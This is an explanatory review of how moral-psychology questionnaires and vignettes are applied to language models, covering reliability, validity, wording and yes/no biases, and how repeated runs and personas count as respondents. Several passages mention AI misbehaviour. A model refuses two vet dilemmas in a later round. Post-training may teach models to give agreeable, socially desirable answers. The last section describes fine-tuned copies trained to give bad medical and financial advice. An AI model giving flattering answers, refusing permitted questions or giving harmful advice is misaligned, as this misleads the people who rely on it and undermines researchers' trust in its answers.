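# Can the Measurement Methods of Moral Psychology Be Used on Language Models?

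## What does it mean to measure a moral attribute, and how is a language model tested for one?

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge acts as right or wrong. Its usual tools are questionnaires, in which people rate general statements about morality, and vignettes, short descriptions of an act that people rate for how wrong it is. Since about 2022, researchers have also used these tools to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A model will answer almost any questionnaire, but whether its answers mean what a person's answers mean is a question for psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

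In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave vignettes to open models of the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The vignettes describe cruelty, cheating and acts that many people find impure, such as a man cooking and eating his dog after a car has killed it. The models rated statements about the act's wrongness, the punishment it deserves, its harm and its consequences, one statement at a time, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tak and colleagues averaged wrongness and punishment into a condemnation score, and harm and consequences into a harm score. The two scores ranked the vignettes in largely the same order in every model family.

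Tak and colleagues report only an association. If a model rates the dog vignette "very wrong" and "very harmful", and its ratings of the other vignettes follow much the same pattern, that does not show that the model judges by harm. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.19 between how much a model's argument focuses on harm and how acceptable the model finds the act, and suggests that the harm framing "led to" the lower ratings. That correlation leaves about 96% of the variation in the ratings unexplained and does not show which, if either, influenced the other.

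To say that the model judges by harm is to assume a good deal:

- The model would give about the same ratings on another run, or with the answer options in another order.
- The harm item registers harm and the wrongness item registers wrongness. If both only register how bad the vignette sounds, they will correlate very well, and the study has measured one thing twice.
- Something in the model corresponds to perceived harm and varies from vignette to vignette.
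- That something raises the wrongness rating. Condemnation does not raise the harm rating instead, and no third factor raises both.
- The model responds to the vignette in the prompt, and does not repeat what people have written about a well-known test item.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Perceived harm and concern for fairness are latent constructs, which means researchers cannot observe them directly and must infer them from a pattern of answers. The quality of this inference depends on two properties.

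Reliability is the consistency of a score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms. Test–retest reliability is how stable scores are when the same respondent takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is how closely scores agree between versions of a test that differ in wording but not in meaning. Internal consistency is how closely responses agree across items that are supposed to measure the same thing. For example, a model's "harm" and "consequences" ratings should rise and fall together.

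Unreliable scores limit the correlations a study can observe. If two measures have reliabilities *a* and *b*, and their errors are unrelated, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*ab*). Lin gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. In the dog vignette, however, lurid wording could raise the harm and wrongness ratings together. Their errors would then be related, and the observed correlation would be too high.

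Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. A score can be reliable without being valid. In Lin's example, a fever thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, which reveals almost nothing about the water. Following the professional standards for testing, Lin treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, not of the questionnaire itself. An interpretation that is valid for people therefore needs new evidence when the respondent is a model. That evidence can come from the content of the items, the process that produces the answers, the correlations among items, relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores.

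### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what this evidence shows. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered attributes that have no agreed measure. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a set of predicted relations, which they called a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A network for concern about harm might predict that people with high scores condemn cruelty to animals more strongly and give more to charity, and that scores are only weakly related to vocabulary size. Predictions that hold support both the test and the theory. When a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test or the theory, but the failure alone does not show which.

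Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test such networks quantitatively even with human respondents, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. A comparison between models and people may therefore rely on a measure that has not been validated for people.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because a rise in temperature makes the mercury rise. Correlations can be evidence that a test meets the condition, but they are not what makes it valid.

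The two accounts can disagree about language models. Suppose a model has learned from human writing that people who stress suffering also condemn cruelty and approve of charity. Its answers might then reproduce every correlation in the network. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, that looks like strong support for the measure. On the account of Borsboom and colleagues, it is weak evidence, since the correlations may come from the training text while nothing in the model varies with harm and produces the ratings. Lin agrees with them at least in warning that favourable statistics leave open what, if anything, the score refers to in the model. A defender of networks can reply that the predictions must also cover what the model does outside the questionnaire, where a model that only reproduces human answers should fail to match them.

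Researchers can also make a weaker claim. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state causes it. This is often enough for describing and comparing models. But a pattern in the answers cannot cause the answers that make it up, so under this definition "the model condemned the act because of the harm" no longer explains the model's answer.

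### The theories and their instruments

Most of the instruments researchers give to models come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, each with its own evolutionary origin. The five usually listed are care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity (against degradation). Cultures and political groups differ in how much weight they give each concern. American liberals give much more weight to care and fairness than to the others, while conservatives weight the five more evenly.

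The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives respondents a score for each foundation on the list. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) prints it in full. The questionnaire has thirty scored items, six per foundation. In one half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are to right and wrong. In the other half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that chastity is an important virtue. Two extra items, one of them on the moral relevance of being good at math, catch careless respondents. A foundation's score is the mean of its six answers.

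Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a 36-item revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2023. It divides fairness into equality, the idea that people should receive the same, and proportionality, the idea that they should receive what they have earned. One proportionality item is the statement that a worker's raise should reflect their effort.

Questionnaires of this kind collect people's views about their own principles. In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, respondents instead rate how wrong particular acts are, such as a man whipping his pony because it broke loose from its pen. Some vignettes serve as controls and describe acts that breach only social conventions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports average ratings of about zero on these controls for models from most of the providers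 it covers, which is modest evidence that the models distinguish unconventional acts from immoral ones.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, published by Guy Kahane and colleagues in 2018, is based instead on utilitarianism, the philosophical view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Four of its nine items concern instrumental harm, including one which states that harming an innocent person is right when it is a necessary means of helping several others. The other five concern impartial beneficence, the willingness to count a stranger's good as equal to one's own. "Caring about harm" is ambiguous on this scale, because a person who wants the least total harm will agree with the instrumental harm items, while a person who refuses to inflict any harm will disagree with them.

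The theory of dyadic morality, the work of the psychologist Kurt Gray and collaborators, denies that the foundations are separate mechanisms. All moral judgment, on this view, compares an act with a single template: an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim, or "patient". Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the core of it as

wrongness ∝ *f*(agent's intentionality × patient's vulnerability × causal force of the harm),

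where the multiplication is a placeholder for some interaction among the three. If the patient cannot suffer, wrongness falls to zero, which is why people see nothing immoral in damaging a rock. All three quantities are perceptions. Two people who disagree about an act run the same computation on different inputs: one of them sees a victim where the other does not. And when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, people supply one, such as "society".

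This last point gives the theory a causal loop, in which perceived harm makes an act seem wrong and seeming wrong makes it look harmful. So even if dyadic morality held for a language model, a high harm rating might be an effect of condemnation as well as a cause.

The theories also differ over what a correlation between harm and wrongness would show. Both lead us to expect a positive correlation across a pool that mixes cruelty with milder or stranger acts, because the cruel acts are rated high on both scales. Acts like eating the dead dog are more informative because the theories differ on them. According to foundations theory, people can condemn these acts as degrading whether or not they see any harm, while dyadic morality predicts that people who condemn them do see harm. Psychologists still dispute the human evidence on this, and a single correlation over the whole pool, such as the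 one Tak and colleagues computed for models, cannot decide between the theories.

### How to give the test to a model

The researcher first writes the prompt, the text that the model receives. It normally contains an instruction, the permitted answers and one item. Abdulhai and colleagues added a worked example, a sentence about the sky being blue labelled "very relevant", to show the model what an answer looks like. Because the model might copy the label, they rotated it through all six possible ratings.

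Researchers must also choose an answer format. Most studies keep the rating scale of the human instrument. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, instead paired vignettes describing violations of different moral foundations and had models choose the morally worse one. Other studies let the model write freely and score the text afterwards, which is closer to ordinary use but harder to standardise. Seemingly trivial choices, such as the order of the options, can change the answers.

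Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or word fragment). The model assigns every possible token *i* a number *z*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the number for "wrong" is one higher than the number for "not wrong". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "wrong" about 73% of the time. At 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time, and at 0 it always does, because the program always takes the most probable token. A slight preference for "wrong" then produces the same answers as a strong one. Lin notes that the setting with the best test–retest reliability may therefore be the one least like the model's ordinary use.

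A researcher must also decide whether to present each item in a fresh context or in a shared one, where the model's earlier answers remain visible and influence later ones. Abdulhai and colleagues used a fresh context for every item. A shared context makes internal consistency hard to interpret, because a model that has just rated an act harmful may call it wrong merely because that continues the text coherently.

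Some studies add a persona, a description of the person the model should answer as, which can be as short as "You are politically liberal." According to Ye and colleagues, researchers use personas to simulate many participants with one model and to test how easily a prompt can change the model's apparent values.

The simple way to get the model's answer is to let it write and then match its text against the permitted labels. If the software exposes the probabilities of the first token, researchers can read them directly and get the 73% in the example above without sampling hundreds of answers. Wasson and colleagues did this, and they acknowledge the limitation that the first token comes before any reasoning. They ran all five of their models with reasoning switched off, although models that reason first can reach different conclusions.

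Finally, the researcher combines the answers. Abdulhai and colleagues took the most frequent answer to each item, reasoning that a mean could produce a value no human respondent can give, and then averaged the items for each foundation. They report fifty repetitions per item in the main text but six in the appendix. The difference may matter less than it seems, because they used a temperature of 0, at which repeated answers could hardly differ except through the example label, which rotated among six values.

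Averaging can also produce a ranking that a model's individual answers don't support. Wasson and colleagues tested whether models rank moral violations at all. A ranking requires transitivity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. They gave each of five models twelve sets of choices, covering six levels of severity in two orders of presentation. Of the sixty sets, 36 fitted a single ranking under a lenient criterion and only 8 under a strict one. When they averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models produced a clear and nearly identical ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the sets that went into it, so the averages alone would be misleading evidence that these models put care first.

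### What training brings to the answers

A chatbot goes through two kinds of training before it answers a questionnaire. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from a vast corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Lin warns that this can teach a model to agree and to give socially desirable answers, so it may endorse an item because raters liked similar replies.

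It may also change how much the answers vary. Abdulhai and colleagues list the spread of answers to the first ten items for two versions of GPT-3. The earlier version's answers varied on all ten. The later version, which they believed OpenAI had trained on human feedback, gave answers that did not vary on five items and varied more than the earlier version's on the other five. Two versions of an old model are weak evidence about the cause, but methods that analyse variation will have trouble with items whose answers don't vary.

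For harm in particular, preference training creates a rival explanation of a model's judgements. Developers train models to avoid harmful output, so a model might condemn a vignette because it resembles such output. There is a hint of this in *CORDA* (2026), a test in which the prompt gives the model a ranking of moral principles to apply. Models followed the ranking more readily when the harm was indirect, caused by pulling a lever, than when they had to endorse a directly harmful act in a transplant case. They failed most clearly when the prescribed principle was to minimise total harm, which a model that simply weighed harm should have found easy to follow. A trained aversion can still be a real concern for harm, since people acquire theirs too. The important question is whether training produced a response to the harm in the situation or to certain words and types of scene.

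The test items may be in the training data. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has been online for years, and the appendix of Abdulhai and colleagues reprints every item and the scoring key. They raise the possibility that GPT-3 had learned from questionnaires that people had already filled in. Such a model could give highly consistent answers, with the same correlations found in human responses, by reproducing patterns from its training data.

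### Describing a model, simulating people, modelling the mind

A study's claim determines how much of this it has to rule out. Lin separates three kinds of claim about models and argues that each needs all the evidence required for the one before it, plus more.

The least demanding claim is a behavioural characterisation, which describes what a model does under stated conditions. An example is "In this format, the model's wrongness ratings rise with its harm ratings." Such a claim requires reliable answers. If it uses a psychological term such as "concern for harm", it also requires evidence of construct validity.

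Human simulation is the claim that a model's answers can stand in for people's. To support this claim, the answers must also match human data and keep matching when the test changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows how a match can mislead. People and GPT-4o-mini both approved of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, with mean ratings of 2.56 and 3.70. When the researchers changed the item so that the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, the human mean fell to −0.32, while the model's rose slightly to 3.81.

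Cognitive modelling goes further still by using the language model to learn how human judgment works. The computations that produce the model's answers must therefore be informative about the processes in people, and similar answers alone are not enough.

The claim "the model judges by harm" does not fit neatly into any of these levels. It is about the model alone, so it could be true even if the model's ratings looked nothing like a person's. But it is also about what causes the ratings, and even a careful description of the ratings does not include their cause.

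## Do a model's moral answers survive a change of wording?

A person who thinks an act is wrong will usually say so whether "wrong" is the first answer option or the last. Researchers who treat a model's answers as moral judgments assume the same of the model. They can test this by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

Some changes to a question should not affect the results. Swapping the order of the options, renaming "Case 1" as "(A)" or replacing a full stop with a question mark adds no information about the act. Asking "Do you oppose it?" instead of "Do you approve of it?" adds none either, provided the researcher counts "no" as support. If the results differ across these versions, the difference is measurement error.

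Other changes may matter. A first-person story comes from someone with a stake in the verdict, so a careful judge might trust it less than an outsider's account of the same events. And if a model has to give reasons before its verdict, the reasons may properly change the verdict. (Edits that alter the act itself, for instance by removing the victim, test something else, because a good measure ought to respond to them.)

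### Relabelling the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put such choices to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. It concluded that the models broadly shared the human preferences for sparing humans over pets and for saving more lives.

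In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) first used 50,000 scenarios to reproduce an earlier study's results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost exactly. They then kept the scenarios but changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

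A model that always picks "(B)" should show no preferences in a balanced experiment, yet the analysis found strong ones. Oh and Demberg traced these preferences to the program that generated the scenarios. It had made the option favouring the larger group Case 1 in 6,256 scenarios and Case 2 in only 2,086. In all 24,831 comparisons of passengers with pedestrians, it had put the same side under the same label. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would have seemed to favour large groups, old people and males.

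Oh and Demberg rebalanced the scenarios and gave each one to four open models in sixteen versions, which combined eight prompt formats with two sets of labels. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer in all sixteen versions for 12.6% of the scenarios. The three smaller models did so for at most 1.3%.

Oh and Demberg infer that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the models did not understand the task. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the large Llama model chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. But another explanation is that a respondent with no preference between saving men and saving women still has to pick one, and the label alone may decide the choice.

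The results for single attributes fit this second explanation fairly well. For each attribute, Oh and Demberg selected about a thousand scenarios whose options differed only in that attribute. They counted a scenario as unstable unless the model made the same choice under all three versions of the prompt. Random guessing would make 75% of scenarios unstable. The large Llama model averaged 70% unstable scenarios for gender, but 22% for the number of lives and 16% for humans against pets. So there is some evidence that this later model has the two preferences Takemoto stressed, but almost none for a claim about its preference between men and women.

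### What a "no" is made of

Many moral dilemmas end in a yes/no question, so it is especially important to test whether reversing the question's polarity changes a model's answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares four models with people. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

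In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that the same choice required a "yes", a bias that people did not show. This yes/no bias also appeared in a second study, with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, with everyday conflicts from the internet forum Reddit. In the fourth, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias but the version with only pre-training did not, so post-training is probably the source, at least in this model.

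Wasson and colleagues point out that human moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios and the phrasing of questions. They consider it unsettled whether these effects are generally larger in models.

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" has contradicted itself, but the cause is unclear. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) points out that after the instruction "answer yes or no", "no" is the option printed last, a particular word, and a negative verdict. The model could be answering "no" for any of these reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports that other changes to the form of the task can also shift a verdict while the story stays the same.

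Huang separated a model's moral stance from its response biases by reversing the question wording, answer order and answer labels in balanced pairs. Suppose an answer in favour of the action scores +1 and an answer against it scores −1. If the model's stance is *t* and its bias towards "no" is *b*, the "approve" question gives an average of *t* − *b* and the "oppose" question gives *t* + *b*. Half the sum of the two averages is the stance, and half their difference is the bias. Printing "no or yes" in half the prompts then splits this bias into a position effect, which reverses with the printed order, and a preference for the answer "no", which does not. Prompts such as "A for yes, B for no", also given with the letters swapped, show whether the model favours a letter or the answer it stands for.

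Huang used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. In the first version of the study, from July 2026, a Claude Haiku model had a pull towards "no" of 0.86, where 1 would mean answering "no" every time. Position accounted for 0.33 of this and the answer word for 0.53. A Claude Sonnet model had a pull of 0.32, and GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost none. When the answers had arbitrary labels, the pull towards the negative verdict disappeared in every frontier model.

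A later, enlarged version, with ten models and 1.35 million calls, complicates that last finding. GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, had an overall yes/no bias of 0.08 but a bias of 0.42 tied to the verdict itself. The ordinary yes/no format had hidden this second bias because each word always goes with the same verdict. Measurements of wording bias can also depend on the wording. When Huang reversed the whole question instead of only the verb, the estimate fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

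The size of the bias also depends on the dilemmas. Huang models the probability of an answer in favour of the action as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *θ* is the model's stance from −1 to +1, *m* is the push from the format, and *s* sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Take *m* = *s* = 0.3. For a dilemma on which the model is evenly torn (*θ* = 0), the two formats give 73% and 27%. For one on which its stance is firm (*θ* = 0.9), they give 98% and 88%. A test made of easy dilemmas can therefore make a biased model look robust. Gemini 3 Flash had an average bias near zero partly because only three dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also had an average near zero, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, which is much better evidence of robustness.

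### Changing the narrator or asking for reasons first

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied some changes that might reasonably affect a judgment and some that should not. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a separate model rewrite them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

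Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, seem to have had a small effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. They changed 7.5% of verdicts, whereas a single new run on unedited posts would probably differ from the usual verdict in some 3 to 5% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the 7.5% to be within ordinary inconsistency because, on average, 8.3% of unedited posts received differing verdicts over three runs. But the 8.3% figure allows three chances for a disagreement, while the figure for edits allows only one.

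Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, and third-person versions had a larger effect than first-person ones. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. But the rewrites also removed the forum's slang and conventions, so the 24.3% reflects the change of genre as well as the change of narrator.

In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. His actions hadn't changed, but a reader might reasonably take the new sentence as evidence of how he treats other people's complaints.

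Changes to the procedure had effects of similar size. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, which may be the proper result of reasoning. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate block of text that precedes it, changed 22.5%, which is harder to defend. With no instructions or answer options, the models mostly gave supportive advice, and the share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Some of that fall may come from how the advice was sorted into verdicts. Another model did the sorting, and two human annotators doing the same task agreed on only 66% of responses.

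Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the procedure matters more than the content edits, but their two samples are not quite comparable. They tested procedures on a smaller sample of posts, drawn equally from the four fault categories. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, which was by far the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of posts whose verdicts could easily change.

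### Does the judgment itself move?

Huang interprets instability differently from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. In the July version, Huang wrote that the shift "lives in the readout, not in the judgment". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva hold that narrative form and task structure help produce the judgment, so the model may have no settled verdict for a better question to uncover.

Huang had each model give graded ratings of the same dilemmas in 24 versions, which combined two scales, three phrasings, both directions of the scale, and questions about the action or its alternative. On an axis from −1 to +1, a typical frontier model's stance on a dilemma varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while its stances on different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points. Models that answered in their own words ordered the dilemmas in much the same way, with a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings.

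These findings are compatible with much of what van Nuenen and Sachdeva observed. If a post lies close to the boundary between "no one at fault" and "narrator at fault", a small shift in the underlying rating can change the category. They found that posts with inconsistent verdicts on repetition were also the most likely to change verdict after an edit, just as Huang found the largest format effects near a tie.

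But Huang never changed the text of a dilemma, so stable ratings in that study cannot show that the judgment stays the same when the narrator changes. A fair test, which neither study ran, would collect Huang's balanced ratings for the rewritten Reddit posts. Huang's account would gain support if the average rating stayed the same while the verdict categories flipped. If the ratings changed too, the change of narrator would have changed the judgment itself.

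Stable ratings also don't show whether the model responds to the harm or only to grim words, since all 24 versions contain the same story.

### Averaging over wordings and splitting the variance

Researchers can deal with irrelevant wording effects by averaging over them. They first run each vignette several times in every combination of option order, labels and polarity, which makes eight combinations if each factor has two versions. They then recode the answers so that a high score always means the same thing, and average over the combinations. A pull towards the last option largely cancels out because it favours each verdict equally often.

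The third step is to split the variance of the individual ratings into parts. The table shows this split for an invented model that rates the wrongness of various acts from 0 to 10.

| Source | Variance | Share | What it looks like |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Scenario | 5.0 | 50% | Some acts get higher ratings than others under every wording |
| Wording | 1.0 | 10% | One wording raises the ratings of all acts equally |
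| Scenario × wording | 3.5 | 35% | A change of wording alters which acts get the highest ratings |
| Run | 0.5 | 5% | The same prompt gets different ratings when repeated |

The differences between repeated answers to one prompt give the run variance. The average difference between wordings gives the wording variance, after allowing for chance, and the interaction is what remains when a wording affects some acts more than others. If the purpose is to rank the acts, the reliability of the average is

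*V*(scenario) / [*V*(scenario) + *V*(interaction)/*w* + *V*(run)/(*w* × *n*)],

with *w* wordings and *n* runs of each. The variance from wording alone drops out because it moves all acts together, though it still matters for a claim such as "the model rates theft at 7".

The invented model's reliability is 5/9, or 0.56, with one run of one wording. A hundred runs of that wording raise it only to 0.59, whereas ten wordings with one run each raise it to 0.93.

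The table's nine-to-one ratio of wording effects to run effects is based on Huang's data. In the median configuration, the form of a rating question accounted for about 90% of the variance between its versions, and repetition accounted for 10%. Huang's frontier models separated the dilemmas better than the invented model does. Their comparable reliability for one randomly chosen version was 0.79 to 0.97.

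Researchers still have to decide which wordings are equivalent. The largest share of Huang's form variance came from whether the question asked if an act is "acceptable", if it is "right" or if one "should" do it. Those questions differ in meaning. Someone may find it acceptable to leave a boring party early without thinking that one should, so part of this variance may be a sensible response to different questions.

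The run row also explains why identical answers at a temperature of 0 are weak evidence of reliability. Repeating the prompt at that setting mainly checks that the program does the same thing twice, and provides no information about the interaction row. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an extreme example. With one order of answer options, GPT-3.5 described its politics as "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of about a thousand runs. With the order reversed, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. Test–retest reliability looked almost perfect, but the answer depended on which option came last.

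At temperatures above 0, a model can still repeat its verdicts fairly consistently but change many of them when the prompt is altered. Of the four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent on repetition, giving the same verdict in all three runs for 96% of posts. But it was also the most affected by moving the instructions to the system prompt, which changed 39 of its 100 verdicts.

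### What unreliable ratings do to correlations

Wording effects can make ratings less reliable, which weakens the correlation between two measures such as harm and wrongness. If the measures' errors are unrelated, observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y). With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected correlation is about 0.44. Researchers would then find that the two ratings share 19% of their variance, when the true figure is 64%. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that a model's condemnation is unrelated to harm, unless the researchers also report how reliable both ratings are. If the measures in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* had these reliabilities, its correlation of −0.19 would correspond to a true value of about −0.35.

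A bias that pushes both measures in the same direction can instead raise the correlation between them. Suppose harm and wrongness ratings are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. A study pools many prompts, some of which push both ratings up and some of which push both down, adding a shared variance of 1. The expected correlation rises from 0 to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. This happens only if the bias varies across the pooled answers, because shifting every answer by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Acquiescence can cause such variation when some models or personas agree more readily than others.

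Correcting for unreliability would make this error worse. Dividing 0.5 by √0.30 gives 0.91, which would look like a nearly perfect relation between two unrelated things. The researcher has to remove the shared bias first, for example by comparing acts within each wording or by averaging every act over the same balanced set of wordings.

### Are the models of 2026 steadier?

None of these studies gave the same prompts to models from 2023 and from 2026, so the comparison is rough. The frontier models that Huang tested on graded ratings in the summer of 2026 look much steadier than the open models from 2023 and 2024 that Oh and Demberg tested on forced choices. Some of that gap must come from the format, since a forced choice can flip when a rating would barely move. Not all recent models are steady, either. Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model that Huang also tested, varied by 0.40 between versions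 of the rating question without reasoning, and by 0.18 with reasoning.

Newer or larger models are not generally less biased when forced to answer yes or no. Some of the models Huang tested had almost no bias and others had a large one. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest, had the largest bias toward a particular verdict. Reasoning often helps, but unevenly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from 0.13 to 0.02, but the bias toward the word "no" remained. The four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, all from an earlier generation, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

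A reliability estimate can also become outdated even when the model's name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered two dilemmas about a vet in one round of Huang's data collection but refused to answer them in a later round.

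## Is a thousand answers from one model a sample of a thousand respondents?

A researcher can run a vignette through a model a thousand times in an afternoon and get a spreadsheet that looks just like data from a survey of a thousand people. Whether the researcher can analyse it the same way depends on what the thousand answers have in common.

### Why respondents have to be independent

When a thousand people rate how wrong an act is, each person's rating differs from the population average for reasons of their own, such as upbringing or mood. The high and low ratings largely cancel out, so the sample average lies close to the population average. The typical gap between the two averages, called the standard error, is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *n* is the number of people. With *s* = 2 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.06 points.

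Averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual differences only if one person's deviation from the average does not help to predict another's. If one person answers a thousand times, that person's peculiarities affect every answer and do not cancel out. Analysing such repeats as if they came from separate participants is called pseudoreplication.

Fresh runs of one model with one prompt are independent draws from that model's probabilities. But Lin points out that they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are, so counting them as participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. Similarly, imagine a mint whose coins are all bent in different ways. Once someone has picked a coin, its tosses are independent, and a thousand of them measure its bias to within about three percentage points, but they reveal almost nothing about the other coins.

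### Six candidates for one respondent

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends deciding what should count as a respondent by looking for the smallest thing that the study samples or manipulates independently. There are at least six candidates.

| Respondent | What varies | What the results can generalise to | What the answers share |
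|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The random choice of tokens | Further runs of this model with this prompt | Model and prompt |
| Persona | The description of a person | Similar descriptions, as this model portrays them | Model, including its picture of such people |
| Prompt variant | Wording, order or format | Similar wordings, for this model | Model and vignette |
| Fine-tuned copy | A small amount of extra training | Copies of this model with similar extra training | Nearly all of the training |
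| Model | Size, training data and methods | Models like those tested | Much public text, and common methods |
| Model family | The developer | Models from similar developers | Much public text, and common methods |

More runs give a more precise estimate of one model's average under one prompt. If a model calls an act wrong 73% of the time, a thousand runs estimate that figure with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. They don't show how often the model would call the act wrong under another prompt, or how often another model would.

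Even for a single item, repeating the question can add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the correct one. Each model judged each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On the main set of items, the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that mistook a wrong answer for a right one usually did so again, so more repeats would not have corrected the error.

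The same model answers for every persona, even though personas look more like people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of persona. In one, the prompt lists traits such as age, gender and education. A researcher can write a thousand such descriptions, but if the model exaggerates how conservatives differ from liberals, it does so for every conservative persona, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the exaggerated difference.

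The other kind is a "digital twin", built from a real person's interviews or survey answers. Twins are more like separate respondents because each is based on a different person. In one study that Hullman and colleagues review, twins of about a thousand people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But errors that the twins share do not cancel out. Hullman and colleagues argue that past agreement between models and people cannot rule out a systematic bias in the next study. To confirm a hypothesis about people, researchers need some human answers, which they can combine statistically with the simulated ones.

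Prompt variants are the right unit of analysis for a claim about one model's answers across wordings. Thirty wordings can support such a claim, but they can't be counted as thirty respondents with their own moral views.

Fine-tuned copies, which developers make by training an existing model a little further, are closer to separate respondents, but perhaps not by much. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined copies of one Qwen model that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A direction in the internal activity linked to broad misbehaviour was very similar across the separately trained copies (0.90, against a chance level of 0.11). This may be partly because all the copies had learned to give bad advice, but Nadaf also found the underlying structure in the original model before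 the extra training.

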